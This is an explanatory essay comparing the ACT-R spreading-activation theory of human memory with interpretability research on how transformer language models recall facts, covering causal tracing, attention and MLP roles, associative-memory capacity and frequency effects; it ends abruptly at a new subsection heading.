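# Spreading activation as a model of factual recall and association in transformers

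## What is spreading activation, and what does it predict?

Spreading activation is the theory that human memory stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts, and that thinking of one concept partly activates its neighbours, making them easier to retrieve. Psychologists have used it since the 1970s to explain why people recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse", and why they can take longer to confirm a fact about someone when they know many other facts about that person.

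Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also retrieve facts. Nearly all of them use a neural network design called the transformer. A transformer learns by predicting text, without being given a network of concepts, and that text mentions some facts many thousands of times and others once. Since the theory also starts from how often a memory has come up and what it has come up with, we can ask whether the theory predicts what a transformer recalls, which wrong answers it gives, and what happens when someone edits one of its facts.

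If a transformer fits the theory of spreading activation, it might only behave as the theory predicts, or it might also work as the theory describes, with something like activation passing along something like links. The theory's mathematics makes the first much easier to establish than the second.

### The network picture

Ross Quillian proposed the theory in the 1960s and tried to implement it in computer simulations of memory search and language comprehension. In his semantic networks, each concept is a node, and links join it to related concepts. To find how two concepts relate, the model spreads activation outwards from both nodes until the activated regions meet. In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus extended the theory to cover experiments on how people verify sentences and sort things into categories. In their version, links differ in strength, and activation weakens as it travels.

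A network of five concepts is enough to see how this works:

vehicle — fire engine — red — cherries — fruit

Thinking of "red" sends activation to both "fire engine" and "cherries", so a person who has to name something red might say either. If the person has just been thinking about vehicles, "fire engine" receives activation from both "vehicle" and "red", and the person will probably say "fire engine". After a mention of fruit, the person will probably say "cherries" instead. Some activation from "vehicle" also passes through "fire engine" and "red" to "cherries", three links away, but little of it remains by then.

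The concept "red" may be linked to roses, blood, stop signs and Mars. The number of facts or associations attached to a concept is called its fan. According to Anderson (1983), when more paths lead out of a node, the node sends less activation down each one, and retrieval slows.

### The ACT-R equations

The network picture gives directions (more, less, faster, slower) but no quantities. The quantities come from ACT-R, a theory of cognition that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed and that also runs as a computer program. ACT-R stores factual knowledge in chunks, small records such as "3 + 4 = 7" or "the lawyer is in the store". Anderson, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, set out the standard form of its memory equations in 2004. The central one gives the activation of a chunk:

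A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

A_i is the activation of chunk i, and B_i is its base-level activation, or how available the chunk is before any cue arrives. The sum runs over the cues j, the concepts the person is currently attending to. W_j is the share of attention that goes to cue j, and S_ji is the associative strength from j to i, or how much activation cue j passes to chunk i. Modellers usually fix the total attention W at 1 and divide it equally among the cues, so with two cues each W_j is 0.5.

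Associative strength depends on fan:

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

Here S is a constant, the maximum strength of a link, and fan_j is the number of facts attached to cue j. Many models set S to about 2. Because link strength depends on the natural logarithm (ln) of the fan, adding a second fact to a concept weakens its links far more than adding a twentieth. A cue that is not part of a chunk passes no activation to it.

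Base-level activation depends on the history of the chunk:

B_i = ln Σ_k t_k^(−d)

Each past use k contributes an amount that shrinks with t_k, the time since that use. The decay rate d is 0.5 by default, so a use four hours ago counts half as much as a use one hour ago. The base level is the logarithm of the sum of these contributions, so frequent use and recent use both raise it.

Two further equations turn activation into behaviour. The time to retrieve a chunk is

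T_i = F e^(−A_i)

where F is a scaling factor that differs from task to task. The probability of retrieving it at all is

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A_i − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s, typically about 0.4, is the amount of noise in the system. For transformers the second equation matters more. A standard transformer runs the same number of layers for every token it produces, whether the fact is easy or hard, so there is no direct counterpart to a person's hesitation. Researchers testing the theory on models mostly have to work with accuracy and with the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers.

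ACT-R kept the name "spreading activation", but its activation spreads only from the cues to the chunks that contain them. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996) point out in *Working Memory* that ACT-R has no multilink spread, unlike its predecessor ACT*.

### A worked example

For example, the chunk "the lawyer is in the store" has two cues, "lawyer" and "store". Suppose B = 0, S = 2 and F = 1 second. If each cue belongs only to this fact, ln(1) = 0 and each link has the full strength of 2. The activation is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.00, and the retrieval time is e^(−2), or 0.14 seconds. The other rows of the table show the results when each cue belongs to two or three facts. The last column uses a threshold of about 1.05, which comes from setting F = 1 in the 2004 article's rule of thumb, F = 0.35 e^τ.

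| Fan of both cues | Strength of each link | Activation | Retrieval time | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 s | 91% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 s | 66% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 s | 41% |

When both cues have the same fan, retrieval time is proportional to that fan, because the exponential in the time equation undoes the logarithm in the strength equation.

Practice counteracts the effect of fan. If a person has used the fact twice as often, with the additional uses spread over the same ages as the old ones, the sum inside B doubles and B rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling the fan of both cues lowers activation by 0.5 × ln 2 for each cue, or 0.69 in total. The two changes therefore cancel, and the fact is as easy to retrieve as before.

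The condition about ages matters because, when practice continues at an even pace, doubling the number of uses takes twice as long, and the early uses fade in the meantime. Anderson derives an approximate base level of C + 0.5 ln(n) for n evenly paced uses, where C depends on the pace. Doubling n then adds only 0.35, which is enough to make up for a doubled fan on one cue but not on both. Practice also offset fan in an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson. After ten days of practice, people recognised high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised low-fan sentences at the start, although a difference between the two remained.

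The examples so far involve only one chunk, but errors come from competition between several. ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial, gives an example in which memory contains three sentences that place a hippie in the park, the church and the bank, and one other sentence about the bank. The probe is "the hippie is in the bank". The tutorial sets S to 1.6 and counts each concept as one of its own associations, so the fans, 4 for "hippie" and 3 for "bank", are one higher than they would be in the 2004 article. The correct sentence receives activation from both cues and reaches 0.358. The other two hippie sentences receive it from "hippie" alone and reach 0.107. The correct sentence is the most active, but sentences that share only one of these words with the probe are also activated and compete with it.

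Add noise and a rival will sometimes come out on top. Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, give the formula for how often:

P(i) = e^(M_i/t) / Σ_j e^(M_j/t)

M_i is the activation of chunk i minus a penalty for any mismatch with the request, and t reflects the noise. Each candidate's share of the probability grows exponentially with M_i. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere needed partial matching to model people who had to remember a string of digits while solving an equation. Most of the errors were misretrievals, in which a person retrieved a related item instead of the right one.

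### Activation as a prediction

Anderson came to favour an explanation of why activation should have this form that starts from what a memory system is for, without referring to the brain.

Anderson and Milson published a "rational analysis" of memory in 1989. A person has too many memories to check them all, so a good system would make each one available in proportion to how likely it is to be needed at that moment. Considering a memory uses resources (C) and finding the right one brings a gain (G), so the search should stop once C is greater than pG, where p is the probability that the memory is needed. To estimate p from past use, Anderson and Milson used a mathematical model of how often readers take out library books.

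In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler measured need probability directly. They counted words in 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, words that parents said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email over nearly five years. Each occurrence stood for a demand on someone's memory, since a reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to recall who that is. In the headlines, the chance that a word would appear on day 101 equaled the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. In all three sources, the chance of an appearance also fell as a power function of the time since the last one. Psychologists had found the same shapes for practice and forgetting in people since the nineteenth century.

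On this reading, base-level activation is the log odds that a memory will be needed, given only its history. The cues then update that estimate. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior log odds plus a term for the evidence. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) matches B_i to the prior log odds and the activation from cues to the evidence term. In one of the paper's examples, taken from Schooler's headline data, the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing in a headline on a given day, but a 75% chance on days when "virus" appeared.

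This suggests a way to measure associative strength without counting links. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, writes it as

S_ji ≈ ln[P(i|j) / P(i)]

where P(i) is the probability of needing i in general and P(i|j) the probability of needing it when j is present. For "virus" and "AIDS" the ratio is 0.75 / 0.018, or about 42, and its logarithm is 3.7. Computational linguists know the same quantity as pointwise mutual information and calculate it from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear together.

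The formula with fan is a special case of this one. Suppose memory holds m facts, all equally likely to be needed, and n of them contain the concept j, so the fan of j is n. Without a cue, the probability that any given fact is needed is 1/m. Once j appears, the probability is 1/n for each fact that contains it. The ratio of the second probability to the first is m/n, and its logarithm is ln m − ln n, or S − ln(fan) with S = ln m. Fan can therefore be used to estimate the probability when we don't know which of a concept's facts are needed most often.

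That is a reasonable simplification for laboratory sentences, which participants study equally often, but not for general knowledge. In *Constraining Bayesian Inference with Cognitive Architectures*, Thomson and Lebiere note that with S at its usual value, a link turns inhibitory once a concept appears in more than about six to eight facts, so a model of long-term knowledge would consist mostly of inhibitory links. If France had 1,000 facts attached and S were 2, each of its links would have a strength of 2 − ln(1,000), or −4.9, and thinking of France would make it harder to think of Paris. In the frequency-weighted form, Paris keeps a strong link as long as a good share of what people write about France concerns Paris. Earlier versions of ACT-R learned the ratios for this form from experience, but Thomson and Lebiere report that the strengths drifted ever further below zero as a model's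 memory grew, which is why the developers dropped it. That problem came from running a simulation for a long time, whereas the ratio can be calculated directly from word counts in a large collection of text.

The step to language models is now short. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it, and training pushes it towards the true conditional probabilities. For a single cue j and a next word i, it is always the case that

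ln P(i|j) = ln P(i) + ln[P(i|j) / P(i)]

The first term on the right measures how common the word is, and the second measures how strongly the cue points to it. This equation is the activation equation with one cue and full attention. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, draw the same connection between rational analysis and next-token prediction. Schooler also co-authored the headline study.

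The correspondence is imperfect even in theory. Measured in log odds, "virus" raises "AIDS" by 5.1 rather than 3.7, and the two measures agree only for items that remain improbable after the cue. The tutorial *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) criticizes writers on ACT-R for using the term "log odds" without proving that their quantities are log odds. A larger difference appears with several cues. ACT-R adds up each cue's separate contribution, whereas a transformer can respond to the cues' combination and order. For example, "capital" and "France" together single out Paris in a way that neither word does alone. Human memories also fade between tests, whereas a trained model's probabilities stay the same unless someone trains it further.

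The resemblance also makes it harder to tell whether a transformer uses spreading activation. Anderson and Schooler said that their analysis does not commit them to any mechanism of retrieval. It describes what a good predictor should do, however it is built. A transformer that predicts text well should favour common facts and respond to related words because the text itself has those regularities, whether or not the model contains anything resembling links. Matching the theory on points like these is therefore only weak evidence about how the model works inside.

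### The parts of a transformer

Suppose a model receives the text "The capital of France is". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's many layers reads this vector and adds its output to it. The vector at the last position gradually comes to contain the information the model needs to predict the next token.

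Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position and brings over a mixture of what is stored at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. For example, a head at "is" could fetch information from "France". An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers think MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

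After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, using the same form of equation that ACT-R uses for choosing among competing chunks. If " Paris" has a higher logit than " Lyon", it gets a higher probability, and each one-unit increase in the difference between their logits multiplies the odds by the same factor. This makes the logit the closest thing in a transformer to the activation of an answer. The similarity is only mathematical, since softmax would work the same way on scores produced by any process.

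A transformer can get a fact from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed while the model is in use, or from its prompt, which is the text it is currently reading. Answering "Paris" when asked only for the capital of France is parametric recall, because the fact has to come from the weights. If the prompt is "The hippie is in the park. Where is the hippie?", the model performs in-context recall, and attention heads can look up the answer in the prompt.

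The theory applies differently to parametric recall and to recall from the prompt. How often a fact appeared in training can affect parametric recall only through the weights. Psychologists study fan using lists of invented sentences, and the nearest equivalent for a model is a list of facts in the prompt, so Cao and colleagues look for fan effects there. They treat the tokens of one studied fact as the counterpart of a chunk, and the words that a test question shares with that fact as the counterpart of the cues. In place of activation, they measure the log odds that the model calls a test item old rather than new. They do not assume that this score arises in the same way as ACT-R activation. Such an experiment tests how a model searches its prompt, and the results may not hold for what the model learned in training.

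### Six predictions

Applied to transformers, the theory gives six predictions that researchers can test.

1. Facts that appear often in training are easier to recall. Base-level activation grows with the logarithm of use, so going from 10 mentions to 100 should raise the score of the right answer about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Almost any account of learning predicts that frequency helps in some way, which makes the shape of the curve more informative than the fact that it rises.

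2. Related cues help. A word or fact in the prompt should raise the probability of an answer it is linked to, and should do so more when the two co-occur more than chance would suggest. In people this is priming.

3. Many associations hurt. The two formulas for associative strength disagree about which facts suffer. If raw fan is what counts, every fact about a well-known subject should be harder to reach from that subject. With frequency weighting, the damage falls on facts that make up a small share of what people write about it, and France can have any number of facts attached without endangering Paris.

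4. Errors are strong associates. A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong should answer "Sydney" far more often than "Oslo", because "Sydney" receives activation from "Australia" and is common in its own right. Global matching, a rival family of memory theories, also expects errors to resemble the right answer, so the identity of the wrong answers will not settle which theory is correct.

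5. Activation crosses several links and weakens on the way. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model should partly activate France without having read the word, and longer chains should work less well. This prediction belongs to Quillian and to Collins and Loftus. ACT-R's equations contain only a single step, so they neither gain nor lose by the result.

6. Strong facts resist change, while changes reach their neighbours. ACT-R has no equation for overwriting a fact, and this prediction extends the theory beyond what its developers tested. If an old answer has 1,000 uses behind it and a new one has a single use of the same age, the old one leads by ln(1,000), or 6.9 units of activation, and a weak edit should fail. A successful edit should disturb other facts that share a concept with it. Under the fan formula the disturbance depends on how crowded the concept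 already is: a second fact takes 0.69 off the strength of the first, but the hundred-and-first takes only 0.01 off each of the others. Edits to obscure subjects should therefore do more damage nearby than edits to famous ones.

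## How does a transformer recall a fact?

The six predictions are mostly about a model's answers, so researchers have to look inside a transformer to find out how it gets from a question to an answer. Unlike psychologists studying people, they can read every number inside an openly published model, change any of them, and see how this affects the answer.

Suppose a model reads "The Colosseum is in the country of" and answers "Italy". The prompt contains a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being in a country), and the model has to produce the answer at the last token, "of". To do this, it must combine the subject and the relation and retrieve "Italy" from its weights.

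### From the subject to the answer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing to find where this happens. The method compares three runs of the same prompt. In the first, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all of its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens at the input, which obscures which building the question is about, so the model will probably answer wrongly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector at one token and one layer. If "Italy" becomes much more probable again, that vector carried information the model needed.

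They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late layers at the last token of the prompt also mattered, and there attention contributed more than the MLP layers. This second site was expected, since the model produces its answer there.

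The site at the subject was the new finding. Attention heads copy only from earlier positions, so the vector at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the later words "is in the country of". The MLP layers at that position therefore operate without any information about what the question will be.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what this vector contains. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Disabling ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention reduced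 it by less than 30%. The conversion into words is only approximate, particularly in early layers, but the effect of disabling the MLP layers strongly suggests that they supply the attributes, a process the researchers call subject enrichment.

Geva and colleagues then traced how the information travels to the last token. They blocked the last token from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and a 28-layer model called GPT-J. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, reduced the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject had its effect in later layers, where it reduced the probability by up to 60%. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the subject's information does.

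The last step is to extract the answer. For 68% of the questions, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL sent the last token a vector whose top word was already the model's final answer. MLP layers did this for 31%. At extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer.

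### The additive account

The enriched vector contains many candidates, and the model has to choose "Italy" over "Rome" or "ruins". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that it does this largely by addition. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations.

Their method, direct logit attribution, works because the residual stream is a sum and the step from the final vector to the logits is close to linear. This let the researchers calculate how much each component added to the logit of "Italy" or any other token. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

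They used this split to sort the heads. For each relation, they averaged each head's contributions to the right answer over all the prompts with that relation. They called a head a subject head if the part from the subject was more than ten times the part from the relation, a relation head if the part from the relation was more than ten times the part from the subject, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed heads is fuzzy.

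The table shows what each mechanism adds at the last token of our prompt. The shares are averages over all 106 prompts, and they leave out several components that push the right answer down.

| Mechanism | Where it gets its information | What it raises | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Countries in general | 24% |
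| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, along with other countries and other facts | 27% |
| MLP layers | The vector at the last token | Countries in general | 30% |

Relation heads and MLP layers promote mostly the same countries regardless of the subject. To test this for the relation heads, the researchers swapped the outputs of the five most important ones between prompts about different subjects. On average, the swaps did little harm to the model's performance.

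Several mechanisms can together pick out "Italy" even if none does so alone, because their contributions to the logits add up and the sum is highest for the candidate they share. Suppose the subject raises the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" by 2 each, and the relation raises those of "Italy" and "Greece" by 2 each. If these are the only candidates, the subject alone would leave "Italy" and "Rome" tied at 47%. With both contributions, "Italy" has a logit of 4 and the others have 2, which gives "Italy" a probability of 79%.

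The model's ranking for the Colosseum prompt looks like the result of such a sum. "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Egypt" was 14th, "Greece" 16th, "ancient" 34th and "ruins" 98th, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Albania and Rome each match only half of the question, since Albania is a country with little connection to the Colosseum and Rome is the city where it stands.

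Some subject heads raise attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. If the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" significantly. Chughtai and colleagues describe such heads as misfiring. What a head raises depends on the subject. The sport heads they examined raise no sport for Stephen Hawking, and one of them raises "fight" for the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attend to the subject more when the prompt asks for something relevant, and all of these heads concern countries.

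They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. For "is in the country of", the loss rose to between three and eight times its original level, depending on the mechanism. How much each mechanism matters also depends on the relation. Removing the relation heads increased the loss by 710% for questions about countries, but by only 11% for questions about the main nutrient in a food.

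This is good evidence that all four mechanisms matter in Pythia-2.8b, at least for simple categories such as sports and countries. It is weaker evidence about failures of recall, since the researchers only used prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. The results were also less clear-cut in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, where one relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the player had evidently already reached the words "plays the sport of". Larger models may therefore mix information about the subject and the relation before they add up the results.

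### Weights as an associative memory

Addition can explain how a model chooses among attributes, but an MLP layer first has to produce those attributes from the subject. Meng and colleagues suggest that a weight matrix in the layer works as a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from 1972. Each stored fact has two vectors: a key k, which represents the subject, and a value v, which represents what the model should recall about it. In the simplest version, the matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

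W = Σ_i v_i k_i^T

To look up fact j, the model multiplies the matrix by the key k_j:

W k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + Σ_{i≠j} v_i (k_i · k_j)

If all keys have length 1, the first term is the value we want. The second term, called crosstalk, is the sum of the other facts' values, each weighted by how similar its key is to k_j. Perpendicular keys cause no crosstalk because their similarity is zero.

A memory with two dimensions is enough to show the effect. Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.6. Let the value for France be (1, 0) and the value for Italy (0, 1). The matrix is then

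W = [1, 0; 0.6, 0.8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by the Colosseum's key gives (0.6, 1). The memory returns Italy at full strength, plus France at 0.6 because of the resemblance to the Eiffel Tower. The right answer still wins.

Suppose we add the Arc de Triomphe, also in France, with the key (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the Colosseum's key is 0.96, so looking up the Colosseum now returns France at 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56 and Italy at 1. The stronger result is France, even though the Colosseum's own entry hasn't changed.

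This looks like the interference that psychologists observe in people, but fan isn't the cause. In ACT-R, facts compete when they share a cue. Here each landmark has only one fact, and the facts compete because the landmarks have similar keys.

The example exaggerates the crosstalk. Three keys can't all be very different in two dimensions, but large models use vectors with thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost perpendicular. Meng and colleagues also assume a better storage rule than the plain sum. Their W is the matrix that brings W k_i as close as possible to v_i across all the stored facts, which compensates for some of the overlap between keys. If the memory held only the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, this rule would remove the crosstalk completely. They later used the same mathematics to edit individual facts.

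Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that such a memory can hold close to one fact per weight. If the keys have d dimensions and must all be perpendicular, a d × d matrix can hold only d facts. With random keys, even the plain sum can hold d² facts, up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1,000, the limit is 1,000 facts with perpendicular keys and on the order of a million with random keys, before allowing for the logarithmic factor. Random keys work because the right answer only needs the highest score, and a moderate amount of crosstalk changes the scores without changing which answer scores highest.

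The proof for the plain sum assumes that no two subjects share an answer. Without this assumption, the capacity may fall to as little as d. The landmarks show how, since the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe both added to the score for France.

Nichani and colleagues proved similar results for MLP layers and for a transformer with a single layer. On an artificial task in which every question combines a subject with a relation, the transformer can answer every question correctly if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. They also proved that no other method could store the facts in much less space. These theorems don't show that training would find suitable weights. But when the researchers trained small transformers on the task, the number of facts a model could learn did grow in proportion to its size, and more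 attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP layer. The theory is related to Hopfield networks, an older model of memory, but it only requires selecting an answer from a fixed list, not reproducing a stored pattern exactly.

### What later studies changed

The account so far comes mainly from studies of GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, all small by current standards. Later studies support its outline but dispute several details, including the last step.

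*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) identifies two attention heads in GPT-2 small that move a country's name to the last token when the prompt asks for its capital. "France" becomes prominent there first, and "Paris" overtakes it one layer later. According to Lv and colleagues, a deep MLP layer turns "France" into "Paris". This conflicts with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the MLP layers at the last token raise the same candidates for every subject. The two accounts overlap, though, because one of the heads Lv and colleagues found could also produce capitals by itself. The combination of the two mechanisms may well vary between models, and between relations within one model.

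The roles of attention and MLP layers at the subject also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect.

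Further tests by Choe and colleagues gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they removed one attention layer from the path, the one where the effect was most concentrated, and this reduced the benefit of restoring the subject's vector by only 8%. Removing an MLP layer reduced it by 84%. But when they silenced attention in five consecutive early layers, far fewer of the model's top words were related to the subject. They give more weight to this last test because information can take another route around a single missing layer. However, early attention layers also gather the pieces of a long name at its last token, so silencing them may remove the facts by garbling the name. Model family doesn't reliably predict the pattern either, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the same test.

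*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two important sites in all the language models it covers, one in early layers at the subject and one in later layers at the last token. Both attention and MLP layers were active at each site. The location of recall therefore seems more consistent across models than the component responsible for it.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, challenge the idea that a fact has one location. They looked for the layers the subject's vector has to pass through before a model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vector for "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". Over 2,000 prompts per model, this averaged around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then replaced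 as many of the earlier steps as possible with activity from the same question about Bill Gates, keeping only the layers the model needed to still answer "German".

The shortest paths they found this way averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input as a step. A third of the LLaMA paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of the facts, the researchers also found a second path to the same answer, usually through deeper layers. They caution that a model left alone might never use this second path. Even so, it is hard to say that one layer stores a fact if the vector needs several layers to produce it and can often reach it by another path.

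The order of events has held up better. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested it in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families by moving vectors between prompts. In one example, the experimenter replaces the vector at the last token of a question about the capital of France with one from a question about the language of Japan. A replacement in the middle layers tends to produce "French", so the vector must carry the new relation but not yet the new subject. A replacement in the late layers tends to produce "Japanese". By the main measure, the relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did, a gap of 31–44% of the model's depth. A stricter threshold reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 layers but did not change the order. Information about the subject was already present at the subject's own token, where swapping vectors changed the answer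 in 90–100% of cases even in the early layers.

### How the ACT-R equation compares

We can now set this mechanism beside the ACT-R equation, A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji.

The closest match between ACT-R and a transformer is the product W_j S_ji, the attention on a cue multiplied by the strength of its link to a memory. When a head attends to token j, it multiplies the information there by an attention weight, and the result raises or lowers the logit of answer i. Direct logit attribution calculates this product, apart from a rescaling step. The attention weights of a single head add up to 1, as in ACT-R. But a transformer has many heads in every layer, and it computes their weights for each prompt instead of dividing attention equally.

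Activation corresponds less closely to logits, because ACT-R gives activation to a chunk, which is a complete fact, while a transformer gives a logit to each token. The token "Italy" has only one logit, whichever fact about Italy raised it.

The base level B_i has no single counterpart. Relation heads consistently favour some countries over others. Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer of the models they studied shifts predictions towards common words and away from the right answer. Both effects favour certain answers whatever the subject, but they apply to words rather than facts. If a model has often read that the Colosseum is in Italy, that practice would have to strengthen the weights that lead from "Colosseum" to "Italy". Those weights are also the counterpart of S_ji, so a transformer may not keep B_i and S_ji separate.

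Fan is also difficult to map onto a transformer. In ACT-R, every additional fact about the Colosseum weakens the links to all the others, but the additive account does not divide a fixed amount of activation among a subject's attributes. A similar limit can still arise when a subject has many facts. In one construction that Nichani and colleagues analyse, each subject produces the sum of all its possible answers, which works only if the vectors have roughly as many dimensions as there are answers in the sum. With more answers than that, the subject's facts would interfere with one another because of noise between the answers, not because each link is weaker.

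Spreading activation fits the mechanism well in that the cues add up and attributes become active whether or not anyone has asked for them. "Albania" and "Rome" resemble the rival sentences about the hippie, which gained activation because they shared one word with the probe. Part of this agreement comes from the transformer's design, since every component has to work by adding to the residual stream. The largely separate contributions of the subject and the relation in Pythia-2.8b are more informative, but this finding was weaker in Pythia-6.9b.

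Transformers have no direct counterpart to retrieval time, but the depth at which an answer becomes available might serve as a substitute. Hochman and colleagues found that some facts did not become available until layer 15 or even 20, far later than average. In some cases, broad relations such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than specific ones such as the location of a headquarters, but the two models ranked the relations differently. No measure of depth yet behaves like human reaction time.

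A semantic network also has a separate node for the Colosseum, whereas a transformer represents it as a pattern across thousands of numbers that also take part in the patterns for other things. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found exceptions that come closer to being nodes. They used 200 well-known people and places to search the MLP layers of seven models for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity. When they multiplied the activity of one such neuron in Qwen2.5-7B by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 entities, 131 had a neuron with this kind of selective effect.

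Activating a neuron could also make the model recall facts about an entity. The researchers replaced the name in a question with an "X", gave the "X" the average vector of many entities, and switched on the neuron for the missing entity. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five words for 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when they used another entity's neuron. The Obama neuron also usually responded to misspellings of his name. However, the effects were weaker in the other six models, and all of the entities were famous. The neuron also lacks the links that a node has in a spreading-activation network. It adds a vector to the residual stream, and later layers have to turn that vector into facts.

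The most serious mismatch concerns the type of a relation. Philip II of Macedon's father was Amyntas and his son was Alexander the Great, so questions about who his father was and who his son was both call for a man's name. If the relation only raised the activation of men's names in general, both questions would have much the same candidates, and the far more famous Alexander would probably be the answer to both. The activation equation has the same problem because it includes the strength of a link but not its type. ACT-R instead specifies the type in the retrieval request and penalises chunks that do not match.

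To answer both questions correctly, a transformer has to use the relation to select among the facts about Philip. Geva and colleagues describe the last token doing this by using the relation to query the subject's vector, but Chughtai and colleagues found few heads that work this way. Agarwal's experiments fit either account, because if the last token indicates that the answer should be a language and the heads then add general facts about France, the sum will favour "French" even without any selection. Which account is right may also depend on the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how strongly its features concentrate in individual attention heads. The additive account has the most support for countries and sports, where a subject usually has just one suitable answer,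 so a model can answer correctly without distinguishing one type of link from another.

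## Are facts that appear often in training easier to recall?

The Colosseum probably appears many thousands of times in a model's training data, while a village church in Umbria may appear only once. ACT-R's base-level equation predicts that this difference affects how easily the model recalls facts about each, and it also predicts how ease of recall should vary with frequency.

Developers usually shuffle a language model's training text, so the uses of different facts have roughly the same spread of ages, and base-level activation should rise with the logarithm of frequency. Under the retrieval equation, recall plotted against the logarithm of frequency should then form an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for the rarest facts, climbs through a middle range and levels off near 100%. A straight line can fit only the middle part. The odds of recall (the chance of success divided by the chance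 of failure) should grow by the same factor with every tenfold increase in frequency. With ACT-R's noise at its typical value of 0.4, that factor is 10^(1/0.4), or about 316.

### Early findings on rare facts

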